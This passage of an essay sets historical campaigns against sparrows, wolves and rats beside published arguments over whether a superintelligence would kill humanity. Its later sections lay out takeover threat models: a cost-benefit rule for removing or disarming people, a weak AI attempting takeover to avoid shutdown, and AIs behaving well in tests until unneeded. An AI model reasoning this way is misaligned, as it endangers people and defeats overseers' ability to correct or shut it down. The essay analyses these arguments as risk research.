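The campaign in the earlier example cost $25 million and would have been worthwhile at any cost up to $35.2 million. If it kills 100,000 rats, it is still worthwhile as long as w is below $102. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one human death at more than $13 million. At that value, the campaign would not be worthwhile if it killed even one person.

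In the cases covered so far, the people in charge seem to have treated w as zero or nearly zero. Today's wildlife managers usually say that science guides their decisions, but Santiago-Ávila, Lynn and Treves point out in *Inappropriate consideration of animal interests in predator management* that science alone cannot determine how people ought to treat animals. A manager who counts only dead sheep and the cost of traps has in effect set w at zero, perhaps without noticing.

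The history shows that people can exterminate animals without hating them. But these people gave the animals' lives little weight from the start, so the history doesn't show that they would have done the same if they had valued those lives highly. Similarly, a superintelligence would not need to hate humans to remove them, but we can't infer from pest campaigns what it would do if it cared about humans.

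Some hunters respected the animals they killed, which could suggest that they cared about them, but this kind of respect is not moral concern. Lopez describes a man who had shot about thirty wolves from a plane and flown hunters who shot almost four hundred more. He spoke with "awed respect" of how the wolves kept running after they were shot. The man admired their will to live without treating it as a reason to let them live, and it may even have made the hunt more exciting.

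Conservationists are a better example. Many of them think a rat's pain matters, but they poison rats because they believe saving a bird species matters more. If so, w is positive and the campaign goes ahead anyway. So a little moral concern may not be enough to save an animal when people have strong reasons to kill it, including concern for other animals. But conservationists give a rat far less weight than most people give a human. They accept a poison that takes days to kill because it works, and no public health department would treat people that way to save a bird.

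Wars and massacres are better evidence of what happens to beings whose lives people normally value highly. People have often killed one another for land or safety, so high moral standing does not fully protect those who have it. But the killers have also often begun by persuading themselves that their victims were vermin.

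## What stopped the killing

In March 1960 Mao Zedong told officials to stop killing sparrows, two years into a campaign that had killed about two billion of them. He did so because insects were eating the crops and stripping the leaves from city trees, and scientists had finally persuaded him that sparrows ate the insects. Few other campaigns did so much harm to the people who carried them out. The killing of American wolves slowed for different reasons, including protests, new laws and cheaper ways of protecting livestock.

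### China's sparrows

Farmers complained to Mao in 1955 that sparrows ate grain, so he put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate nationwide, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how biologists objected. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that Frederick the Great had tried to eliminate Prussia's sparrows in 1744, but insect outbreaks followed and he had to import new birds. Sparrows live mostly on grain in winter, but insects can make up 70 to 80 per cent of a fledgling's diet.

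Mao went ahead anyway. Millions of people destroyed nests, smashed eggs and beat pots and pans to keep the sparrows in the air until they died of exhaustion. Some sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, whose staff refused to let anyone in to chase them out. People surrounded the embassy and drummed for two days, and the Poles had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

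Nobody counted China's sparrows or crop insects reliably at the time, so Frank and colleagues used environmental data and recent bird sightings to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. Counties with better habitat should have had more sparrows to lose. The researchers then compared harvests and human deaths in more and less suitable counties, before and after the campaign began. The harvest and death figures came mainly from local histories published in the 1990s, when officials no longer had targets to meet.

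In the half of counties less suitable for sparrows, yearly deaths rose from 11.8 per 1,000 people in 1954–57 to 17.9 in 1958–61. In the more suitable half, they rose from 12.3 to 21.2. Famine and bad policy hit both halves, but deaths rose by 2.8 per 1,000 more in the more suitable half. When the researchers weighted counties by population and allowed for lasting differences between them, the gap was 5.1 per 1,000.

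A county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows than another lost an extra 5.3 per cent of its rice and 8.7 per cent of its wheat. Its sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the harvest lost during the famine of 1959–61, and nearly two million deaths (6.5 per cent of the total), to the killing of sparrows.

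The government made matters worse by demanding more grain from the counties that had lost the most, probably because it expected killing sparrows to increase harvests. Frank and colleagues think the loss of the birds alone would probably not have killed so many people. The estimate of two million deaths is less certain than the finding that harvests fell. The extra deaths were concentrated in 1960, and in one version of the analysis, which covered all four years, the effect on deaths was indistinguishable from zero.

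In November 1959 Zhang Jinfu, the academy's party secretary, sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. Zhang made much the same argument as Zhu had, but by then people could see the insects. Bedbugs replaced sparrows on the list the following April. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union to rebuild the population, although Frank and colleagues could not confirm this.

Mao's planners counted the grain that sparrows ate but ignored the grain they saved by eating insects. The campaign against sparrows stopped only after officials noticed that people were being harmed and attributed the harm to the loss of the birds. By then the sparrow had almost vanished from China. This kind of self-interest protects only animals that turn out to be useful, and rats, flies and mosquitoes remained targets.

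### Scientists and the public

American zoologists made a similar argument for predators. At a 1924 meeting of the American Society of Mammalogists, several of them argued that predators kept rodents in check and attacked the Biological Survey's use of poison, which killed many harmless animals. Edward Goldman of the Survey replied the next year that large predators no longer had a place in an advancing civilisation.

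The scientists lost at first. In 1931 Congress authorised another ten years of predator control, at up to $1 million a year. They had more success with the National Park Service, whose director announced the same year that it would end its general campaigns against predators. By then Yellowstone had few wolves left, if any.

As a young man, Aldo Leopold wanted New Mexico cleared of wolves, and he took decades to change his mind. In "Thinking Like a Mountain", an essay he wrote in 1944, he remembered shooting at a pack and reaching an old wolf in time to see "a fierce green fire dying in her eyes". He went on campaigning against predators for years after that hunt, though the essay can read like a sudden conversion.

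What happened to deer probably did more to change Leopold's mind. On the Kaibab Plateau in Arizona, government hunters had killed most of the predators, and in the 1920s the deer multiplied, stripped the vegetation and starved. In the 1930s Leopold visited mountains in northern Mexico where wolves still lived, and found the deer and the land in much better condition. The Kaibab is weaker evidence than he thought. Graeme Caughley later argued that the deer counts were unreliable, and that the removal of sheep and cattle could also explain the increase. Leopold defended wolves partly because they were useful, as Zhu had defended sparrows, but he also came to believe that other species had a right to continue existing.

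The wider public has moved in the same direction. In 2014 American researchers repeated questions from a 1978 national survey and found that the share of people with a positive view of wolves had risen by 42 per cent. Other researchers link such changes to city life, higher incomes and education. People in cities also don't lose calves to wolves. Researchers in Wisconsin surveyed the same residents of wolf country in 2001 and 2009, a period when wolf numbers grew, and found that their tolerance of wolves had fallen.

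### Laws

In February 1972 President Nixon banned poisoning predators on federal land and by federal employees anywhere. A month later the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its approval of strychnine, cyanide and Compound 1080 for killing predators. These measures removed the cheapest way of killing predators over large areas, but hunters could still use traps, guns and aircraft. The government allowed a cyanide device again in 1975, and President Reagan revoked Nixon's order in 1982.

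The Endangered Species Act of 1973 went further by making it illegal, with some exceptions, to kill animals on a federal list. The gray wolf gained this protection in 1974. According to Knappenberger's *Feds face lawsuit over reversal on wolf recovery plan*, fewer than 1,000 gray wolves remained in 1967, in north-eastern Minnesota and on Isle Royale.

In 1978 the Supreme Court used the Act to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee and save the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The court held that Congress had meant to prevent extinctions whatever the cost. Congress soon created a committee that could exempt projects from the Act, and in 1979 Congress itself exempted the dam.

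Protective laws can therefore restrain people who would gain from killing an animal, but only while legislators and officials support them. In July 2026 the Interior Department cancelled a rule that had automatically protected species classed as threatened (ABC News, *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions*, 2026).

### Dogs, fences and payments

Farmers who can protect their animals cheaply have less reason to kill predators, whatever they think of them. Let f be the yearly cost of protection and g the damage that remains. Eradication then pays only when

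E < p(f + g)/r

In the earlier example, a campaign was worth up to $35.2 million. If dogs and fences cost $400,000 a year and cut the annual damage to $600,000, that maximum would fall to $17.6 million. The $25 million campaign would then cost more than it was worth, even to someone who placed no value on wolves.

Jonathan Miller, who farms in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, lost livestock to wolves until he put up an electric fence, according to KBIA's *Trump plan would allow ranchers to kill wolves* (2026). In one of the few experiments on guard dogs, also in the Upper Peninsula, researchers placed dogs on six cattle farms and compared them with three farms without dogs. Wolves and coyotes used the guarded pastures less. The sample was small, but most other evidence on guard dogs is weaker because it relies on farmers' own impressions.

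A larger project in Idaho combined dogs with extra herders, lights, noise and lines of flags. Over seven years, the rate at which wolves killed sheep was 3.5 times as high in a neighbouring area where ranchers did not use these methods consistently. The areas were not assigned at random, so differences in the land or the wolves may explain some of the gap.

Protecting livestock from wolves can be expensive. KJZZ's *Trump administration asks AZ, NM, CO to potentially drop state-level protections* (2026) quotes an estimate by the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, that wolves can reduce a ranch's revenue by 28 per cent, or $34,642 a year. The federation assumes that wolves kill 2 per cent of calves, that the rest weigh 3.5 per cent less at sale, and that the ranch spends an average amount on avoiding conflict. If the ranch earns its money by selling calves, the first two losses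 come to only about $7,000, so the other four-fifths must be mostly the cost of avoiding conflict. The federation has a reason to choose high figures, but protecting calves may well cost a small ranch more than the calves it would otherwise lose.

Governments can also pay farmers for animals that predators kill, as Wisconsin does. Compensation moves the cost to taxpayers without reducing it, and it may not make farmers more tolerant of predators. In an earlier Wisconsin survey, people who had been paid for lost animals were no more tolerant of wolves than people who had lost animals and received nothing.

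Since 1996 the Swedish government has paid Sami reindeer herders for each wolverine litter born on their grazing land, however many reindeer the wolverines eat. The payments deliberately reward herders for leaving young animals alive, as American bounty hunters did with wolf pups to collect more money later. The number of wolverines more than doubled in about a decade, although better protection from poachers may also have helped.

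### Did people spare wolves only when the threat had gone?

American scientists began protesting after hunters had killed most of the wolves in the West. Congress protected the survivors when most voters lived in cities and would never encounter a wolf. People may therefore have become merciful only when it required almost no sacrifice.

In 1995 and 1996 the United States government released 31 wolves from Canada in Yellowstone, about seventy years after its employees had helped to wipe them out there. Ranchers objected because wolves threatened their livestock. The government gave these wolves weaker protection than usual, so ranchers could shoot any they caught attacking their animals, and a conservation group paid for losses. Most of the Americans who wanted wolves in Yellowstone had no cattle nearby. The release shows that people will restore a dangerous animal when others bear most of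 the danger.

The cynical explanation fits India less well. Wild elephants kill about 500 people there each year and destroy crops, yet the country protects them. Most lawmakers live far from elephants, but many villagers who live near the animals revere them.

Europe's wolves recovered after governments began protecting them in the late twentieth century, helped by the return of forest and deer to abandoned farmland. Researchers counted at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, 58 per cent more than a decade earlier. Wolves killed about 56,000 farm animals a year in the European Union, or roughly one in every 5,000.

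As the wolves returned, support for protecting them weakened. In December 2024 the members of the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, voted to lower the wolf's status from "strictly protected" to "protected". The European Union changed its law to match in June 2025. EU member states can now allow more hunting, as long as they keep their wolf populations in good condition.

The United States has been moving the same way. In November 2025, officials said that federal protection of the gray wolf was "no longer appropriate" and that they would not write a new recovery plan, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Lawsuit seeks mandate for federal government to protect gray wolves* (2026). On 4 September 2026, President Trump ordered the Interior Department to decide whether gray and Mexican wolves still qualify for their current protection. The department has until 3 December and was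 still deciding in late November, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Wolf Protections on the Clock. What Would Change in Wisconsin?* (2026). The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to remove the wolf from the federal list of protected species.

Wolves in the Upper Midwest have easily passed the original recovery target of 100 in Michigan and Wisconsin combined. KBIA reports that those two states have more than 1,900 wolves and that Minnesota has nearly 2,500 more. Critics say the target was too low. Knappenberger reports that the Center for Biological Diversity, which is suing the government, claims wolves occupy less than 15 per cent of their historical range in the United States.

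Damage to the cattle industry does not fully explain the change in policy. *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* (Bolster and Aldhous, 2026) reports that wolves kill few cattle, and that Trump's removal of tariffs on foreign beef is costing ranchers money. But losses to wolves can fall heavily on a few farms, whose owners have good reason to complain even if the national total is small.

People became less willing to protect wolves once the threat returned, though none of these governments has proposed eradicating them again. Even Idaho and Montana, which made wolves easier to hunt and trap in 2021, say they would stop the killing if numbers fell too low. But a federal judge questioned the states' wolf counts and ordered the Fish and Wildlife Service to reconsider whether western wolves need protection, according to Public Domain's *Denial Of Gray Wolf Protections Violated Endangered Species Act,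 Judge Rules*. The states may be keeping some wolves alive partly to avoid federal control.

Americans are unlikely to have given up eradication because it is too difficult. Their great-grandparents managed it on horseback, and hunters now have aircraft, radio collars and night-vision equipment. Fewer than 8,000 wolves live in the United States outside Alaska. Some of the restraint comes from law and from ranching's declining political influence, but the law exists because many people came to value the animals. So far their concern has kept the species alive, though people still kill wolves that cause trouble.

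### Should people ever cause an extinction on purpose?

Most people who support killing troublesome wolves would still object to exterminating the species. It is harder to decide whether to exterminate a fly that eats living animals. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) asks whether people could ever be justified in wiping out a species on purpose. Its 19 authors, who included ethicists, biologists and social scientists, considered three cases.

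The New World screwworm came closest to qualifying for deliberate extinction. Its maggots cause great suffering, infections are hard to treat, and its recent return suggests that only complete eradication would be permanent. But the species may have value in itself, and it may feed predators or limit the number of deer. Researchers have not studied its ecological role well, though nobody has found serious harm from its long absence in North America. Most of the group found the case for extinction convincing.

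They did not reach the same conclusion about the *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes, although malaria kills more than half a million people a year. They reasoned that people can eliminate the parasite by other means, such as bed nets, vaccines and perhaps a gene drive that spares the mosquitoes. The group would accept a very slight risk of the mosquitoes going extinct, but saw no need to make extinction the goal.

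The third case was the house mouse and two species of rat, which threaten rare birds on islands. A gene drive could remove them more humanely than poison, but an escaped animal might spread it to the rest of the world. The group rejected even a local eradication if it posed more than a negligible risk of global extinction. Since people poison these animals by the thousand, this suggests that they can care a great deal about the survival of rats while placing almost no value on the life of any one rat.

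The group concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, an essay from the same collaboration, adds, "Mere economic interest would not suffice." This test is much stricter than the cost rule. Under it, the screwworm's damage to the cattle industry could not by itself justify eradicating the fly worldwide, even though it could justify removing it from Texas.

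Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped invent CRISPR gene drives, has argued for eradicating the screwworm because of the pain it causes. In his view, people who could prevent such suffering and choose not to are partly responsible for it. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, by contrast, called extinction a kind of "superkilling" because it destroys a form of life as well as its individual members. James Collins, who co-wrote the *Science* article, initially suggested that full extinction might be a line that genetic technology should never cross, according to ASU News' *Gene editing, extinction and ethics* (2025). Gregory Kaebnick, the lead author, described the group's eventual answer as "almost, but not quite".

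The disagreement depends mainly on whether a species has value apart from its members and their effects on others. If it does not, the suffering of millions of animals easily outweighs the loss of the screwworm. If it does, the next question is whether all species have equal value. Kaebnick and colleagues point out that conservationists often say they do, yet conservationists have killed the lice that live only on the endangered California condor. Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that a dislike of parasites may be influencing judgements that people defend by citing the harm parasites do.

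They also ask who should decide. They would usually give the most weight to people who live where the animals do, but extinction would affect everyone who cares about the species. The screwworm could disappear before anyone settles this question. In 2020 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use radiation to sterilise insects, published a plan to eradicate the screwworm from South America with ordinary sterile flies. If each country cleared its own territory, the species would go extinct even if no government had chosen that.

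## Would a superintelligence find humans a threat worth removing?

Nate Soares thinks a superintelligence built by people would have a reason to kill them, because they could presumably build another. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he concedes that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but says a second superintelligence could be a serious opponent. He thinks killing people would be easier than making sure they never built one. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject, makes the same argument and adds that a superintelligence would probably eliminate all its rivals if it had an easy way to do so.

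The argument has three premises:

- People could endanger a superintelligence, chiefly by building a rival.
- Killing them would cost it less than guarding against them.
- Nothing in its aims would weigh enough against killing them.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also argue that an AI could kill people as a side effect of using the Earth's resources. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to the way people destroy orangutans' forests without bearing the animals any ill will. The argument could be right even if people posed no threat.

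### A second superintelligence

The first premise seems to conflict with the idea of a superintelligence. The more powerful an AI is relative to humanity, the more easily it could kill people, but the less it would gain by doing so. If wolves had been unable to hurt calves, no stockmen's association would have offered a $40 bounty per wolf, however easy wolves were to shoot.

Soares argues that people could pose a danger beyond their own strength by building a rival superintelligence, which would only require them to be as capable as the people who built the first. But the rival would start late, against an opponent that might have had years to gather resources and improve itself. It might never catch up if AI systems keep improving rapidly, though it might if progress slows near some limit.

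People may also account for only a small part of the danger a superintelligence faces from rivals. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) points out that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence emerges. Any of these could threaten it sooner than a new system that people had yet to build.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares in the comments on his essay, thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. An AI at war with an equally powerful one might need to expand a few days faster than its opponent, or seize resources that people were using. The threat that led to people's deaths would then be another AI.

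Soares doubts that such conflicts would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. That AI would have the least to fear from people, which makes his first premise harder to defend. MIRI lists a superintelligence "too powerful to view humans as threats" as a separate case, and expects it to kill people as a side effect of building on a huge scale.

### The price of guarding people

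Soares defends the second premise in a footnote, asking, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He argues that guards would have to detect every attempt to build a rival while clever people tried to deceive them.

Christiano replied that guarding would take very few resources. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to it and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. He puts a trillionth of humanity's present resources at about $100 a year. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggested that several superintelligent AI police officers for each person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. An AI society would already have the necessary technology for other purposes.

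MIRI's own policy proposals also suggest that a superintelligence could stop humans from building a rival without using many resources. MIRI wants governments to track the hardware needed for advanced AI and restrict the work to a limited number of monitored sites. If human inspectors could prevent people from building a superintelligence this way, an existing superintelligence presumably could too. It would mainly have to watch chip factories and data centres, rather than eight billion people. Its task would be harder in some respects, because it might have to keep watch indefinitely, and people would probably try harder to evade an AI that had conquered them than a treaty their governments had signed. But these difficulties would have to increase the resources required enormously before they mattered to an AI that had most of the world's resources.

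Even so, Christiano's figures don't refute the second premise, because killing people might take even fewer resources than guarding against them. If guarding took a trillionth of an AI's resources and killing took a tenth of that, an AI that cared only about saving resources would choose killing, although the figures show it would save very little.

An AI could also remove the threat without removing the people. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and trained engineers. If an AI took control of the chip factories and data centres, people could not build a rival for a long time. A few surviving rats can soon overrun an island again, but a few thousand people without industry might need centuries before they could build advanced AI again. An AI that planned very far ahead might still worry about their descendants, but it would presumably be much stronger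 by then.

The threat argument is therefore a stronger reason to disarm humanity than to kill everyone. Killing everyone would make sense only if disarmament took more resources or was less reliable, and the AI put almost no value on human life.

### Slight preferences

Christiano thinks the disagreement depends on that last condition. Sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for their survival could be enough for an AI to do it. He notes that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many odd goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects the preferences of advanced AI systems to be messy too, and doubts that anyone can be confident they would not care at all about the civilization that created them. But an AI that slightly disliked people might kill them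 even if it had nothing to fear from them.

Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI that was completely indifferent to people. He considers it moderately likely that a superintelligence would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to replace people with something that satisfies its preferences better, and he counts that as killing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an agent rarely acts on one preference alone. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or change parasites so they no longer cause agony. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to edit it. An AI could also interpret "free people getting what they want" in many ways that would go badly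 for people. For example, it might grant every wish without safeguards, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

These examples are good reasons not to be reassured by an AI that cares slightly about people. They support the third premise less well, because people survive in several of them, at least for a while. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking whether humanity would flourish, which would require the AI to care about people in a much more specific way than survival would. They offer the examples as illustrations, not predictions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, though they add that the book's title doesn't claim complete certainty.

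A slight preference for keeping people alive protects them only when acting on it requires little sacrifice. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how AIs might treat humans who had lost power, compares people with a hypothetical civilization of intelligent octopuses. Humans probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them required almost no sacrifice and was completely safe, but might if the octopuses were building weapons that could destroy human cities.

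### The middle range of danger

The cost rule for pests can show when the threat argument is strongest, if it also accounts for the consequences of failure. When the RSPB failed to clear Henderson Island of rats, it lost only money, because the rats could not retaliate. Humans could retaliate, so an AI that tried to remove them and failed might lose everything.

Let 100 per cent stand for everything the AI could achieve if people never interfered. Let G be the share it would lose by leaving people in place, counting both the cost of guarding against them and the remaining risk. G does the job that (c + d)/r did in the original rule. Let E be the cost of removing people, q the chance that the attempt fails, and W the share the AI would give up to avoid killing them. If failure means losing everything, an attempt is worth 100 per cent − q − E − W on average, and leaving people alone is worth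 100 per cent − G. Removal therefore pays only when

E + W + q < G

The table applies this to three imaginary AIs. The figures are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| AI | Loss from leaving people in place (G) | Chance that removal fails (q) | Cost of removal (E) | Concern needed to protect people (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 95% | 1% | none |
| Middling | 20% | 3% | 1% | at least 16% |
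| Very powerful | one billionth | negligible | negligible | at least one billionth |

The weak AI has plenty to fear from people but would almost certainly lose a fight with them, so it does better to cooperate or hide. The very powerful AI would win easily but has almost nothing to gain, so even slight concern for people would be enough to protect them. The middling AI is the most dangerous, because people can still do it serious harm and it can probably beat them. It would spare them only if it were willing to give up about a sixth of everything it could achieve.

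Christiano also associates the risk from threat removal with less powerful systems. He writes that killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for "weak AI", which might struggle to make people harmless any other way. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt similarly expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would have more trouble securing victory otherwise. An AI that had won without gaining total dominance might also kill people to keep its power. The systems Christiano and Greenblatt describe are weak only compared with a superintelligence. They can still win, so they belong in the middle row of the table.

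A slight preference for keeping people alive would do little to protect them from such an AI. Greenblatt thinks it could prevent many deaths from industrial expansion, because an AI could slow the expansion or work around people without giving up much. But he thinks it would probably not prevent many deaths during a takeover. Preventing those might require the AI to make human survival one of its main priorities.

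A weak AI could still be dangerous if it had little to lose. Suppose its developers were about to shut it down or replace its aims, so that it would lose 99 per cent of what it could achieve by leaving them in charge. With the same 95 per cent chance of failure and 1 per cent loss from the attempt itself, trying to take control would now be worthwhile, because the expected loss would be 96 per cent instead of 99. Greenblatt points out that failed attempts could also kill many people.

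A middling AI, however, might have reason to wait. If it expected to become very powerful within a year, people would threaten it only during that year. If they had a 2 per cent chance of stopping it in that time, an attack on them that reduced its prospects by 4 per cent in total would make no sense. Rapid progress could therefore weaken the motive for killing people, provided no other AI was growing just as fast.

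### Two estimates of the deaths

Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but are more divided about whether humanity would go extinct. In his notes, Greenblatt tries to estimate how likely extinction would be.

He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 per cent of people then alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. The first figure is an average over many possible outcomes, ranging from almost nobody dying to everybody dying. By extinction he means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years.

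Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

- Industrial expansion. He puts the chance that it would kill a large share of people at about 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.
- AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction.
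- The takeover itself, including failed attempts and killing to keep power. If industrial expansion did not cause extinction, he would expect this to kill 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 23 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. That adds about 26 percentage points and brings the total to around 50.

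Only the third cause covers killing people because they are a threat. It accounts for less than a fifth of the extinction risk, though it could still kill about two billion people on average. Greenblatt's estimates therefore imply that an AI that found people threatening would be much more likely to kill large numbers of them than to hunt down the last survivors.

His estimate for industrial expansion depends heavily on whether an AI would at least slightly prefer to keep people alive. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that it would have at least a small motivation to do so, either because it cared about people or because others would reward it for sparing them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or never got round to acting on it. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives a 68 per cent chance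 that people would have enough protection from industrial expansion. He raises this figure a little because some AIs might care much more than the minimum.

One reader who found the structure of this argument reasonable put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 per cent in the same multiplication gives only a 12 per cent chance of enough protection. Neither Greenblatt nor his reader had direct evidence about a superintelligence's preferences, so their disagreement is hard to settle.

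Greenblatt calls his notes speculative and "pretty low-effort". In a comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three. He later cut the first figure to about 20 per cent. He doesn't think the exact numbers should affect what people do about AI, because humanity would lose control of its future even if everyone survived a takeover. He also warns that survivors could suffer outcomes as bad as death or worse. He sets aside the possibility that we live in a simulation.

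John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about the middle of the range of possible death tolls. Levin expects either few deaths or near-total extinction, mainly because he thinks people would resist desperately if they saw an AI making the Earth uninhabitable. They would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions of people but the survivors cause it so little trouble that it lets them live.

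He also argues that societies limit their losses until their defences fail, after which deaths rise sharply, so only a narrow range of capabilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or that an AI keeps a tiny remnant alive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. His 29 per cent appears to cover all futures with a superintelligence, including those in which it never takes over, so it isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

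Levin's numbers are consistent if takeovers happen only in the first two groups, which have a combined chance of 37 per cent. Nearly everyone would then die in 29 out of 37 takeovers, or 78 per cent. If half of humanity died on average in the other 22 per cent, that would add 11 percentage points, so a takeover would kill 89 per cent of humanity on average. On this reading, Levin thinks a takeover would be far deadlier than Greenblatt does, and most of his hope comes from futures without a takeover.

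Levin is probably right that resistance could turn people who were merely in the way into a threat. But resistance gives an AI a reason to kill people only while they can harm it. In human wars, the winners have usually stopped killing once the losers could no longer fight, even when they hated the losers. An AI that had disarmed humanity might have little reason to keep killing people. The comparison with airliners shows that some disasters have mostly extreme outcomes, but not that an AI takeover would be one of them.

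### Inputs nobody knows

Almost every term in the revised rule is a guess, including q, the chance that an attempt to remove people would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win easily. Kraus, however, argues that intelligence is not the same as power. AI companies could make their systems harder to steal, and simpler AI models could monitor more advanced ones for signs of scheming. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* goes further, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares dramatically underestimate how easy it will be for people to keep control. If that is right, AI systems could stay in the top row of the table for a long time.

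No one knows how long an AI would spend in the middle range, where killing people could benefit it. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming that machine intelligence will leap ahead after crossing some threshold, as human intelligence did after our ancestors' brains grew. He considers such a leap far from certain. If progress were gradual, AI systems might spend years in that range, but people would also have more time to notice the danger and respond.

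G depends on how easily people could build a rival, which depends on how much hardware a superintelligence needs. If it needs a huge data centre, an AI could guard against rivals by watching a few hundred buildings. If researchers eventually learned to build one with a few ordinary computers, the AI might have to watch nearly everyone. G also depends on the AI's patience. A patient AI would give more weight to the effort of guarding against people far into the future, just as a patient government has more reason to pay for eradicating a pest.

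W, the AI's concern for people, may be the hardest term to estimate. Researchers can observe how present systems treat people, but MIRI argues that tests on an AI with no chance of taking over can't show how it would behave if it had one. A misaligned AI could act kindly until it no longer needed to. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of concern, though this doesn't mean the concern is absent.

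An AI might not make this calculation. Levin observes that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona, and he expects some of this irrationality to persist in more advanced ones. An irrational AI might attack people even when it had nothing to gain, as the Ohio farmer tortured wolves he had already trapped.

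## Where humans differ from wolves, rats and ants

When people compare humanity's future with the position of animals, their conclusion depends largely on which animal they choose. The comparison with wolves suggests that a superintelligence would eradicate people, as ranchers eradicated wolves. The comparison with ants suggests neglect, since people poison the ants in their kitchens and build roads over nests, but hardly anyone cares what ants do elsewhere. The comparison with bees suggests managed use, because beekeepers house them and take their honey, and the comparison with dogs suggests ownership.

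People are far more intelligent than wolves, rats, ants and dogs, yet they treat these animals very differently, so a gap in intelligence can't decide the treatment by itself. Ranchers shot wolves because they killed sheep, but fed dogs, which descend from wolves, because they guarded the sheep. To learn anything about a superintelligence from these cases, we have to compare the features that affected how people treated each animal, such as whether it was useful and whether anyone cared about it.

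### What an analogy can establish

The post *analogy bank for ai safety* explains how an argument by analogy works. If a conclusion is true of one thing, it should also be true of a second thing that resembles the first in the relevant ways. For example, someone might argue that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and both may do more harm than good. The argument fails if AI and cigarettes differ in a way that matters for regulation, even if they are otherwise alike.

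Matthew Barnett, a critic of such comparisons, thinks people often pick them for the picture they create. One example he discusses compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but can tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asks why nobody chose a golden retriever instead. He accepts the chimpanzee as an illustration that an AI could turn on its makers, but not as evidence that it probably would.

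The campaigns against wolves and rats show that a more capable species can set out to remove a less capable one for practical reasons, without hating it. To estimate how likely this is, we would have to count all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit our argument, and the answer depends heavily on which cases we consider relevant. If we count all of the roughly two million named species, people have deliberately wiped out perhaps four, which suggests a risk of about one in 500,000. If we count only the five groups of predators in the federal hunters' totals for 1915 to 1921, the estimate rises to at least one in five, because the wolf soon disappeared from nearly all of the American West.

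The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. People avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton, for instance, and he expects a misaligned AI to treat people in one of these ways. But most of the species that people ignore have never got in their way. If a superintelligence saw humans as a threat, the relevant cases would be animals that threatened people's interests, which have fared much worse.

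### Could humans bargain?

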